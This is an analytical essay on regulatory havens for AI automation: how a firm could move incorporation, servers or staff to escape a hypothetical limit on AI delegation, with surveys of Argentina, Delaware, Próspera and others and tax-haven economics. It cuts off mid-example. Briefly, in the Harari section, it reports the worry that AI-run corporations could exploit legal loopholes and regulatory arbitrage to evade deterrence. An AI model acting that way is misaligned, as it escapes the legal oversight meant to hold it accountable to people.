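# Regulatory havens for AI automation: relocation and leakage under limits on AI delegation

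## What is a regulatory haven, and what could an AI firm move to one?

A regulatory haven is a jurisdiction that attracts foreign activity by offering lighter rules, lower taxes or more secrecy than the places the activity comes from. Shipowners with no business in Panama or Liberia register vessels there, and wealthy people in many countries hold property through companies in Jersey or the Cayman Islands. Arranging one's affairs so that a more permissive country's law applies is called jurisdictional arbitrage. It can be entirely legal, as when a shipowner chooses Liberian law and then obeys it.

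Arbitrage of this kind works because a state's law applies to an activity only if some fact, which lawyers call a connecting factor, ties the activity to that state. For a company, this may be its place of incorporation; for a factory, its location; for a sale, the country where the buyer lives. Someone who can easily change the connecting factor can change which law applies.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, such as sending messages, making payments or writing code. AI delegation means handing decisions or whole operations to AI systems that act without a person approving each step. A bank delegates far more when agents decide who gets a mortgage than when clerks sign letters that a model drafted. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that these systems need. Developers use compute for training, which builds a model from data,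 and companies then use it for inference, which runs the finished model to do work. A firm that wants to escape a limit on delegation only has to move the inference, because the limit doesn't depend on where the model was trained.

### The comparison with ships and offshore money

*Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023), an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, is an early comparison of AI with the older havens. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sell AI-written misinformation to a political party in a neighbouring country, though the law at home forbids it. The firm therefore spreads the business across several countries, so that no single state sees all of it. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from an Irish firm, buys training data in a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey.

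Nussbaum also argues that virtual assets should be harder to constrain than large ships, which are easy to track but whose owners still managed to put them under lax law. That may not follow, because a data centre is also large and, unlike a ship, stays in one place. Nussbaum mentions that OpenAI temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy over regulatory questions, which points the other way. An American company changed what it offered because of the law where its users lived, and being based in another country would not obviously have helped it.

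Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), likens AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with expert advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes regulatory arbitrage as "where firms relocate to avoid stricter rules". The report lists it among the problems that countries find harder to handle without strong international coordination, but notes that coordination also has drawbacks, since it constrains sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can take long negotiations. This definition of arbitrage is a little narrow for AI, because a company can rent servers abroad without relocating, and doing so may change which law governs its computing.

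Companies also cite the prospect of relocation as an argument against regulation. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes that safety oversight slows developers down as much as this warning assumes. Firms have an interest in making the threat sound large, so what firms in other industries did when rules tightened deserves more weight than what they said they would do.

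### Why limit delegation?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed case for worrying about delegation. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and perhaps more because these systems can't run without people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, who are also customers. As AI replaces human labour and judgement, that dependence weakens. Each company still has good reason to go along, because AI systems may come to make better and faster decisions, and a firm that insists on strict human oversight could lose out to one that doesn't. States face the same pressure from rival states. Changes in the economy also affect politics, because companies that profit from automation can lobby for more of it, and a government funded by taxes on AI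 profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. People could permanently lose influence without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does roughly what its owner asked.

This argument rests on plausible mechanisms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes those mechanisms and points out that scenarios of this type assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But even people who reject the catastrophic ending may want a person to be accountable for certain decisions.

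Kulveit and colleagues list several remedies, including rules that require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI autonomy in particular domains. They expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries accept the sacrifice, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have given up the most control. Relocation can lead to the same result more directly, because a company in a country with strict limits can become a foreign company and keep its customers.

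### A lender under a hypothetical agreement

Suppose a lender takes applications for personal and small-business loans through its website. For each application, an AI agent checks the documents, fetches the applicant's credit record, estimates the chance of default, and either pays out the money or sends a refusal, without any employee looking at the file.

Now suppose the lender's home country joins an international agreement that requires a named person to approve every refusal and every loan above a certain size. Countries that join are called parties, and the rest are non-parties. No such agreement exists, but the example helps show what a firm gains by moving.

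Suppose the lender gets 1,000 applications a day, and its agents would refuse 400 and grant 50 large loans, so 450 files need a person. At fifteen minutes a file, that is 112.5 hours of work, or fifteen people working seven and a half hours each. Escaping the rule would save the lender roughly fifteen salaries a year and some delay for applicants, and it would not rationally pay more than that to escape. It could also save money at home by having reviewers spend ten seconds on each file and click "approve", which would take one person 75 minutes a day. Firms therefore have little reason to move to a haven if officials barely check compliance at home, because sham review already saves them most of the cost.

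### What the lender can move

The lender could move three things abroad: its legal domicile (the jurisdiction in which it is incorporated), the servers that run its agents, and its staff and management. People who write about AI regulation sometimes fail to distinguish these. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the role cloud companies could play in regulation, does distinguish AI companies that relocate their business from those that "simply" move their workloads, or computing jobs, to a laxer jurisdiction.

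The borrowers usually stay where they are, so the legal effect of a move depends on which connecting factor the drafters of the agreement chose.

| What the lender moves to a non-party | If the rule covers companies incorporated in a party | If the rule covers servers in a party | If the rule covers loans to residents of a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Incorporation only | No longer applies | Applies | Applies |
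| Servers only | Applies | No longer applies | Applies |
| Incorporation and servers | No longer applies | No longer applies | Applies |

In practice, hardly anything else changes when the lender moves only its incorporation. The owners set up a company in the non-party state and transfer the loan business to it, but the same agents run on the same machines near the same head office. Home officials could enter either site, but if the rule covers only domestic companies, they have no legal ground to do so, and the lender has escaped the rule with some paperwork. If the rule uses either of the other connecting factors, it still applies to the lender, and the move achieves nothing.

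Moving only the servers has nearly the opposite effect. The lender now sends applications abroad as data and gets decisions back, and the borrower probably notices nothing. The lender is still a domestic company, so a rule for domestic companies binds it as before, and officials can still order it to hand over its records. But they can't easily check those records against the machines that hold the evidence, such as the log showing whether a person opened a file before the refusal went out, because those machines are in another country. Nussbaum notes that in AI, as in finance, assets are hard to find or seize across borders, and an investigation needs the help of other states. A haven may not want to give that help.

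If the lender makes both moves, it becomes a foreign company that runs foreign machines and lends to the home country's residents over the internet. Only a rule based on where the borrower lives would still apply, and officials would need a way to enforce it against a firm with no office or servers in their country. Whether a state can do that is a large, separate question. An agreement that covered only domestic companies and domestic servers would not apply to this lender at all, and residents would still receive loan refusals that no person had read.

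Staff and managers are harder to move. They have families, and some have knowledge of the local market that is difficult to replace. As long as the directors live in the party state, officials there can question them and perhaps fine them personally, wherever the company is registered. But delegation makes leaving easier because fewer people have to move. A lender whose AI agents do nearly everything may need to persuade only a handful of people, which is much easier than relocating two hundred loan officers. So the firms with the most to gain from escaping the rule may also find it easiest to leave, which is not obviously true of shipping companies or banks.

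The lender could also buy its credit decisions from a supplier abroad without moving anything, much as the firm in Nussbaum's example licenses a model from Ireland. It would then be unclear whether the lender or the supplier had decided to refuse a loan, and a badly drafted agreement might not cover the decision.

Lending is in one respect easier to regulate, because the borrower lives in a particular place and a rule can cover loans to people who live there. A firm whose agents trade on its own account, or write software for clients all over the world, has far fewer ties to any one jurisdiction.

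### What states have agreed so far

None of governments' main international commitments on AI as of December 2026 limits how far a company may delegate decisions. The closest in legal form is the 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, describes it in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* as the first internationally binding legal text on AI. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three by the Council's member states, according to the entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) but does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. In mid-2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed no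 date of entry into force beside the EU's ratification.

The convention also has a different aim. According to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*, it covers public bodies and companies that act on their behalf, while other businesses must deal with the risks themselves or provide equivalent protection. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* lists duties that include transparency, oversight and telling users when content comes from an AI system. None of the listed duties determines who must sign a private lender's refusals.

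Agreements among more countries have so far been weaker. In February 2026, 88 countries, including the United States and China, backed a declaration in New Delhi. Twelve of them had held out until the text described its guidelines as voluntary and non-binding, according to Antena 3's *Cel mai mare acord din istorie privind Inteligența Artificială* (2026). The same month, a summit on military AI in A Coruña produced non-binding principles that do concern delegation, since they would keep humans accountable for AI-driven weapons. Only 35 of the more than 80 countries present endorsed them, and Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration* attributes some of the reluctance to a fear of falling behind rivals with fewer constraints.

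Later in the year, governments mostly set up institutions and channels for communication. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China says will promote cooperation and global governance. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November; President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In November, the United States and nine partners, including the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, signed a declaration on secure supply chains for AI. It sets up working groups on subjects including AI adoption and innovation policy,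 and Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports no limit on what companies may automate.

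## Which governments now offer permissive law for AI?

No international limit on AI delegation exists yet, but several governments already advertise laws that would suit a firm trying to escape one. Some offer a company form for businesses run by AI agents, some offer a legal regime for hosting other people's computing, and Argentina's president promises to leave AI alone. Which of these would help a firm depends on the agreement's connecting factor, and none would free the lender in the earlier example from a rule about loans to residents of a party to the agreement.

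| Jurisdiction | Offer | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Form for automated companies; tax cut for large AI projects; promise not to regulate | Two bills in Congress and a president's word |
| Delaware (United States) | Company that an AI agent manages, within a supervised trial | Draft, not due in the legislature before 2027 |
| Próspera (Honduras) | Company formation by AI agents | Open now, according to its own marketing |
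| Cayman Islands | Company without shareholders | General law in force, which lawyers market for AI |
| Kazakhstan | Hosting under a separate legal framework | The government is still working on it |
| Saudi Arabia | Hosting under a foreign country's law | Draft published in 2025 |
| El Salvador | Promotion of AI | Law passed in 2025 |
| Kyrgyzstan | Special fees in the Naryn zone | Signed government resolution |

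There seems to be no documented case of a firm moving because of any of these offers. Most are too new, or too far from being law, for that to mean much.

### Argentina's promise and Argentina's bill

Argentina's President Javier Milei has made the boldest offer. In June 2026 he and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, wrote a Financial Times article comparing AI-run companies to the Dutch East India Company of 1602, which Milei credits with introducing limited liability. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026), he promised to keep AI unregulated and announced a new legal category, the "non-human corporation", which AI agents or robots would operate. He also promised low taxes. Milei and Sturzenegger wrote, as quoted in Futurism, that human shareholders "may participate, but are not required".

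The bill that the government sent to the Senate is a more modest, general reform that would replace the 1972 companies law, and automated companies are one part of it. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, the original definition was a company that can pursue its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents, without needing employees for ordinary operations. The AI system would not become a legal person. The company would own the assets and owe the debts, as companies do now.

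Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether the original text required a human in charge. Corporate lawyers told Reuters, in an analysis that CNA carried in July, that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee operations, who could use AI to make decisions but would have to supervise the outcome. Computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that AI agents could fill the board in place of people, according to iProfesional. The government later decided to add a requirement for a responsible person, which suggests that the original wording was at best unclear.

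The company would have to pay for damage that its AI systems cause, but that doesn't help victims much if it has few assets. If an automated company with $50,000 in the bank caused $2 million in losses, its victims would recover at most $50,000 from it and would have to find a person to sue for the rest. The Buenos Aires researchers also worry that the people behind the company may spend less on supervision if they rarely bear the consequences.

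The bill also covers decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run partly on software rules recorded on a blockchain and let members vote with digital tokens. *Algocracia y DAO*, a law article on this part of the bill, explains that the organisation's assets would cover harm from its software, while an administrator would answer for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers and breaches of the law. Token holders would have to identify themselves. Milei's office told Reuters that DAOs preferring anonymity could carry on outside the regime, without its legal benefits. The regime therefore doesn't offer the secrecy that many older havens sold.

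### What the Senate did with it

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee in June, saying there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill met objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). It then stalled until the governing party revived the committee debate on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

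Later that month Patricia Bullrich, who leads Milei's party in the Senate, announced that the government would change the text to require someone responsible for every automated company. Bullrich spoke of responsible people, but El Día reports that the role could go to a legal person, meaning another company, if it was competent to control the automated systems. That company would presumably have human directors, though a careless draft might let it be automated too. The conclusion in El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) that the change rules out a company with no human participation may therefore be premature. In the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, a separate bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and includes human responsibility in its title.

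Even the stricter version would allow a great deal of delegation. The lender's AI agents could refuse applicants without anyone reviewing the applications, and the company would comply as long as an administrator supervised the system and was accountable for it. So a country can require accountable humans and still be a haven from rules that require humans to make the decisions.

The companies bill has not become law. iProfesional reported after the August announcement that the bill was still in the Senate, and in early November the Associated Press still described the non-human corporation as Milei's proposal. The ordinary session of Congress was due to end on 30 November. El Litoral's *Del Senado a Diputados* explains that any debate after that date needs an extension or an extraordinary session, for which the president sets the agenda. If the Senate passes the bill, the Deputies must then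 consider it.

### Tax cuts and data centres

The tax offer is in a separate bill, known as the Súper RIGI after an existing incentive scheme for large investments. It is further along, since the Deputies have passed it and Senate committees approved an amended text on 20 November. A vote could come from December. The bill must go back to the Deputies because of the amendments, according to Infobae's *Súper RIGI* (2026).

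Impacto Castex's *El Senado dictaminó el Súper RIGI y modificó el proyecto* reports that the bill would cap income tax at 15% for qualifying projects, compared with 25% under the existing scheme. It would also remove import duties on a project's equipment and supplies and fix employers' payroll contributions at 10%. A project with $100 million in annual taxable profit would save $10 million a year from the lower income tax rate alone. But the scheme is for investments of at least $1 billion in AI and other new industries, so it would not help a lender that wants to avoid paying fifteen reviewers.

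The stability clause could matter more for AI delegation than the tax rate. For 30 years, it would shield approved projects from any change to tax, currency, economic or environmental law that reduced their profits, and foreign tribunals could hear disputes. El Destape's *El Senado avanza con el Súper RIGI*, which is openly hostile to the government, calls this a surrender of jurisdiction. Such clauses reassure investors in a country that changes its rules often. But the clause might also bind Milei's successors, which his promise not to regulate does not do. If a later Argentine government joined an agreement on AI delegation and a tribunal counted the new limit as a change in economic law, the country's largest AI projects might be exempt from it until the 2050s.

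Some conditions have become tighter in the Senate. Projects that use a lot of electricity, possibly including AI data centres, would have to show that they can connect to the grid and secure a supply, according to El Destape's *La Libertad Avanza maquilló el dictamen del Súper RIGI*.

Most of the data centres are still only planned. OpenAI and Sur Energy, a local partner, announced a project of up to $25 billion in October 2025. By the following July it had not "moved forward an inch", according to a column in the Buenos Aires Times (2026). ABC News' *Argentina’s Milei pitches a regulation-free AI haven* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes two other projects. Green Capital, a Polish energy company, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but has no customer yet. The Argentine power company Pampa Energía wants to supply a site near the Vaca Muerta gas fields and is looking for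 developers. Visitor logs show that OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle have sent people to meet Milei or his aides, but Argentina lags behind its neighbours in attracting data centres.

If the sites are built, it will be hard to tell how much the law contributed, because Patagonia also has cold air, strong winds and cheap gas, and Green Capital's head of international development talks about the fight for grid access in Europe and the United States. There is even less evidence that the companies bill has attracted business. In July, Milei's office told Reuters that no company or investment commitment was connected to it. One lawyer in the province of Buenos Aires had received more than a dozen inquiries from entrepreneurs, which is some evidence of interest but not of relocation.

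### Harari's objection

The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the Financial Times within days. According to La Nación's *Yuval Harari cuestionó a Milei por su iniciativa*, he argued that AI corporations could use their superior analytical abilities to become experts in legal loopholes and regulatory arbitrage. He also asked what would deter them from breaking the law. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams* summarises his point as being that an AI system cannot be sent to prison as a human chief executive can. The Buenos Aires Times (2026) reports his warning that a country granting legal personhood to AIs might become an "AI-state", where non-human corporations could govern the inhabitants.

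Milei replied that legal recognition would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*. He has a point about registration, because someone cheated by an unregistered agent may never find anyone to sue, while a registered company has a name and perhaps some assets. But Milei had just promised technology firms that there would be no rules, and without rules registration wouldn't make these companies easier to regulate.

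Harari's argument about prison works better against Milei's article than against the bill, because under the bill a human administrator can go to prison. The argument is somewhat stronger if another company can be the administrator. His worry about arbitrage is probably right, but it has little to do with legal personhood, because a company with an entirely human board can also ask an AI system which country has the lightest rules and then move there.

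### Delaware's AI company

Delaware, where more than two million companies have their legal home, is considering a narrower version of the same idea. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. Both writers advocate the proposal. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software. Nay argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that existing law in several American states did not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company.

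An AIC could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which officials relax some rules for selected firms and observe the results. A company would apply to a committee that includes the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, the chair of the state's AI Commission and some outside lawyers and technologists. The company could request exemption from any Delaware regulation, code provision or licensing requirement, according to Spotlight Delaware. Two members of the committee that proposed the law told the outlet that they couldn't foresee which rules applicants would want waived.

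An admitted AIC would have a single member, either a person or another company, who must keep it adequately capitalised. The agent could direct the AIC to make contracts, hold property and sue. The AIC would have to log its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is a test entity the state doesn't endorse, when the test ends and how to complain. The member would be liable for the AIC's debts only if they failed to fund it or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. If something went wrong, officials could suspend the AIC, revoke its authorisation or ask the Court of Chancery, which handles company disputes, to dissolve it. The programme would expire after 30 months, and the legislature would then decide what to keep.

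The draft excludes banking, so the lender in the example might not qualify, but most other businesses could apply. When Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC might run a small nuclear power plant, he conceded that it might but didn't believe any company would try. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that consumer-protection and criminal law would apply in full. That is hard to reconcile with the option to request a waiver of any part of the Delaware code, unless the committee always refuses such requests. Delaware also cannot waive federal law or the law of another country where an AIC has customers.

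None of this is in force. A state representative on the sandbox subcommittee said the legislature would not consider the draft until 2027, so no firm can have moved to Delaware to become an AIC.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez defend the plan partly by arguing that AI agents can already trade on their own, and that if the United States does not give this activity an accountable home, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. They name no firm that has done so. They also seem to misjudge who would apply. A business that wants anonymity will not volunteer for a committee, a log and a warning to every customer, so Delaware would mostly attract firms that would have remained within reach of a court anyway. It might also attract some firms in between that would accept supervision in exchange for limited liability. Nobody knows how many such firms exist, and finding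 out is a fair reason to run a trial.

The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that both people making the case have an interest in it. One would help run the scheme, and the other's firm leads the partnership developing it and could gain from a new market in supervised AI companies. Delaware has an interest too, since taxes and fees on companies bring in about a third of its revenue and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new entity form would add to this. These interests are a reason to want evidence of the threatened departures, though they don't make the offshore argument wrong.

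### The scholarly version

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose AI-run corporations for a different reason. It is hard to work out which AI system did something harmful, because agents can copy themselves, split up, cooperate with agents from other developers and then disappear. Under the proposal, identifiable humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, and AI systems would run it. The law would treat an action as the company's only if it had a secure digital certificate. An AI manager could give subordinate agents limited permissions under the same certificate.

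The certificate lets courts trace each action to the human owners, who could face liability where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues also hope that A-corps will respond to penalties directly. An agent needs money and compute to pursue any goal, so the agents running an A-corp would avoid fines that drain its resources and would share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would lose their assets and fail. This hope is more speculative because it relies on competition removing badly run companies before they do serious damage.

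A-corps would be stricter than what Milei advertised, because he said that human shareholders were optional. The paper also argues that voluntary adoption would not be enough. This is a problem for any single jurisdiction that offers the form, because the agents most in need of identification could avoid it. An A-corp would also still violate a limit on delegation if nobody approved its individual decisions. Knowing who owns a company is useful after harm has occurred, but the limit is meant to involve a person in the decision before then.

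### Company forms that are already available

Próspera, a privately run special zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, has gone furthest in practice. Próspera's *A jurisdiction for AI agents* advertises that an agent can form a company there from start to finish through a public API, which lets software use the registry directly. The zone offers "legal personality, not personhood", meaning that the agent acts through a company and gets no rights of its own. Identity checks, sanctions screening and questions about beneficial ownership (who ultimately owns the company) still apply.

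So far Próspera has opened only company formation to agents. This saves the owner some form-filling, but that is a small part of running a lender. Próspera does not report how many companies agents have formed or whether any of them moved from another jurisdiction. A firm that moved there to escape a legal risk elsewhere would also take on a new one, because Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the regime behind such zones was unconstitutional.

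The Cayman Islands needed no new law because a Cayman foundation company can already exist without shareholders. Ta (2025), in *Cayman Islands Trends and Developments*, recommends it as an "AI-Driven Entity". Ta reasons that an AI system probably can't own property or make contracts for itself, so it needs a legal entity it can act for, and a foundation company can adapt its governance to the way an AI system makes decisions. Ta also mentions tax mitigation and asset protection. He is a lawyer at a firm that advises on Cayman law, so this is partly an advertisement, and he gives no example of a firm that moved. But the form is already in force, unlike what Argentina and Delaware offer. Existing company law may already contain much of what a haven for automated business needs, and governments that announce new AI categories may do so as much for publicity as for legal effect.

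### Hosting regimes and cheaper sites

Kazakhstan wants to attract servers. Its deputy prime minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, said in October that the government was working on a "data embassy" regime that would let large technology companies operate in the country under a separate international legal framework (Trend, 2026). A data embassy is a site in one country where, by agreement, another country's law governs the data.

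Kazakhstan's special regime does not exist yet, but construction has started. In June the country signed agreements worth $10 billion with Nvidia and the data-centre company Firebird, and Madiyev expects the site to open in the third quarter of 2027. The companies may have hoped for the regime, but they committed without it. Madiyev also advertises quick access to land and competitively priced energy, which may have mattered more to them.

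Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator published a more detailed version, the draft Global AI Hub Law, in April 2025. It would let data in certain Saudi data centres remain under a foreign country's law. Firms could not rely on it because it was only a draft.

Whether a data embassy is a haven from limits on delegation depends on which foreign country's law the host agrees to admit. If that country is a party to the agreement, its limit could still apply to the servers, and its officials might find them easier to inspect than servers in an ordinary foreign data centre. If it is a non-party, the limit does not apply. A host that wants customers from everywhere has little reason to be selective about whose law it admits.

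El Salvador enacted a law in 2025 to promote AI and set up a national AI agency. A law that promotes AI is not necessarily permissive, however, and a foreign lender would benefit from this one only if it were no longer bound by its home country's rules. No well-documented relocation can be attributed to the law.

Kyrgyzstan's offer is also in force but is purely financial. Ordinary businesses in the Naryn Free Economic Zone pay a fee of 1% of their revenue. 24.kg's *Special conditions for crypto mining and AI introduced in Naryn FEZ* describes a resolution under which AI developers, data centres and cryptocurrency miners instead pay a percentage of their electricity costs. The rate is zero in the first year of commercial operation, 1.5% in the second and 3% from the third. These businesses must generate their own power or import it without connecting to the national grid.

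A data centre with $10 million in revenue and $2 million in electricity costs would pay a special fee of $60,000 a year from the third year, instead of the ordinary $100,000. If its electricity cost more than a third of its revenue, the special fee would be higher than the ordinary one. The resolution does not relax any rules on what firms may automate, and 24.kg does not name any company that has accepted the terms.

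## Why do some states sell permissive rules?

A small government can fund much of its budget by selling permissive rules. According to *The Market for Tax Havens* (Laffitte, 2024), a trust in the Cayman Islands costs $500 to register and $500 a year after that, and financial services licences brought in 33% of the territory's tax revenue in 2020. Delaware also relies on company fees. Few large countries try to fund themselves this way, mainly because they would lose too much at home.

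### The small-country advantage

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, explain this with a model of two countries that differ in size. Each taxes goods, and shoppers can cross the border to pay the lower tax. A country that cuts its tax gains customers from the other but collects less from everyone who would have bought at home anyway. The small country sets the lower tax because it has fewer shoppers at home to lose revenue on and more potential customers abroad.

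The same reasoning applies to a registration fee. Suppose a small state has 1 unit of business, its large neighbour has 100, and both charge 20 a unit. If the small state cuts its fee to 5 and draws 10 units from its neighbour, it collects 5 on each of 11 units, and its revenue rises from 20 to 55. The neighbour's revenue falls from 2,000 to 1,800. To win the 10 units back, the neighbour would have to charge 5 on all 100, which would bring in only 500, so it does better to keep its fee at 20 and tolerate the haven.

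Kanbur and Keen also find that the small country loses if both must adopt a common rate anywhere between the two they had chosen, but that both gain from agreeing on a minimum rate in that range. To see why, suppose that in the example with 1 and 100 customers, the large state's customers face border-crossing costs spread evenly between 0 and 30. Each government sets the fee that earns it the most, given the other's fee.

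| | Small state's fee | Large state's fee | Customers who cross | Small state's revenue | Large state's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 10.2 | 20.1 | 33 | 347 | 1,347 |
| Minimum fee of 12 | 12 | 21 | 30 | 372 | 1,470 |
| Common fee of 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 1,500 |

The minimum fee helps even the small state, because the large state faces less undercutting and raises its own fee, so the small state can still charge less. A common fee removes that advantage. If AI havens have similar incentives, they should resist an identical limit on delegation much more than a minimum standard that still lets them be somewhat more permissive than other states.

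These results depend on the details of the model. Yasar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, shows that a common tax rate can benefit the small country when production costs differ between the two countries. Liu and Madden find that in a more general version the bigger country may have the lower expected tax rate, and they doubt that big countries tax more in practice. But models of competition for investment also favour small countries. As Wilson (2014) explains in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries*, a small country cannot affect what capital earns elsewhere, so a modest tax cut there attracts a lot of capital relative to its size.

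Unlike a low fee, a permissive rule could harm the haven's own residents. Havens have often avoided this by keeping the business away from them. For example, the British Virgin Islands' international business company, which pays no tax, needs only one shareholder and discloses little, may not do business in the islands. An AI haven could similarly license lenders to let AI agents reject loan applications, except those from residents.

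### Which states become havens

Tax havens tend to be affluent and well governed as well as small, so size alone does not explain which countries become havens. Dharmapala and Hines (2009) report in *Which countries become tax havens?* that about 15% of countries are havens. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the likelihood of being one rises from 26% to 61% as the quality of its government improves from Brazil's level to Portugal's.

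An earlier version of the paper, Dharmapala and Hines (2006), suggests that low taxes attract little investment to badly governed countries, so those countries gain little by cutting taxes. American firms' investment responds far more to tax differences among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones. It is harder to show that good government causes countries to become havens, since the money that havens earn could also pay for better government. The 2006 version tries to rule this out by using the origin of a country's legal system to predict how well it is governed. This requires legal origin to affect haven status only through the quality of government. Laffitte's data give some reason to doubt that it does. After the 1960s, more than 80% of small countries with British ties were havens, compared with 40% of other small countries, and some scholars think that English common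 law lends itself to tax avoidance.

If AI havens follow the same pattern, Argentina is an unusual candidate because it is large and its rules change often. The Cayman Islands look much more like the havens in these studies. Stability should matter even more to a data centre's owner than to a shell company's, since a shell company can leave within weeks.

### What makes a state start, and what makes it continue

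Laffitte used guidebooks that tax lawyers wrote for their clients, along with other sources, to date 141 legal reforms in 48 havens up to 2000. The dates show when each country became a haven and later updated its laws. The first havens appeared between the world wars, as many countries introduced modern income taxes, and the updates accelerated from the 1970s.

Small states were more likely to become havens when taxes rose nearby. A large but not exceptional rise in neighbouring countries' taxes (one standard deviation) nearly doubled the chance that a very small country would become a haven, though the chance was low to begin with. Havens might also affect their neighbours' taxes, so Laffitte predicted those taxes from changes in the neighbours' democracy and ruling party's ideology, which a nearby haven probably did not cause. The effect was weaker for larger countries and disappeared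 at an area somewhere between those of Comoros and Israel, depending on the method.

Laffitte's explanation for this is that a country's size doesn't affect its income from being a haven, because a customer often needs only a postbox there, but larger countries lose more tax revenue, because low taxes for foreigners tend to pull down taxes on the domestic economy too. This explanation fits company registration well but data centres badly, because they need land and electricity, which large countries have more of. That may be why Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, both very large, advertise hosting rather than shell companies.

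Once a country was a haven, competition from other havens explained its further reforms, while rising taxes nearby no longer did. Laffitte tested this using the independence of British colonies in the Caribbean and the Pacific, many of which then passed offshore laws to raise money. Among territories that never became independent, each new reform within 1,000 kilometres raised an existing haven's chance of passing another reform by 1.2 percentage points. A typical haven had about eight such reforms nearby, which implies a rise of nearly ten percentage points.

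Havens can respond this quickly because laws can't be patented, so any state can copy another's. The British Virgin Islands passed its International Business Companies Act in 1984 and had registered more than 130,000 of these companies by 1994, almost half the market. Anguilla and the Bahamas copied the act almost word for word. Leaked files from offshore firms suggest that such laws attract business, since the number of offshore entities in a country tripled in the ten years after it passed one. If an AI company statute ever earns a state a lot of money, its neighbours could probably copy it soon afterwards.

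Becoming a haven also seems to have raised incomes. Laffitte compares 15 new havens with countries that never became havens and estimates that income per person was 40% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Some of that income belongs to foreigners, so residents probably gained less. Statistics for tiny countries are also often poor, but farmland shrank in the new havens, which suggests that their economies really changed.

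### Why the last haven is the hardest to close

If being a haven is profitable, other countries could pay havens to stop. Elsayyad and Konrad (2012), in *Fighting multiple tax havens*, show that this gets more expensive with each haven that closes. The remaining havens face less competition, so they can charge more and would lose more by closing.

The working-paper version, Elsayyad and Konrad (2010), sets this out for one high-tax country and two havens. Suppose residents of the high-tax country own $100 million. The country taxes this money at 20%, the highest rate it can charge. $50 million never leaves, $10 million will go only to haven A and $10 million only to haven B, perhaps because of language or distance, and the other $30 million goes to whichever haven charges less. Neither haven can charge more than 20%, because its customers would then rather pay the high-tax country's tax.

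Each haven can guarantee itself $2 million by charging its loyal customers the full 20%. The two undercut each other to win the other $30 million, which in the model leaves each with an expected profit of only $2 million. If A closes, B can charge 20% on $40 million and earn $8 million.

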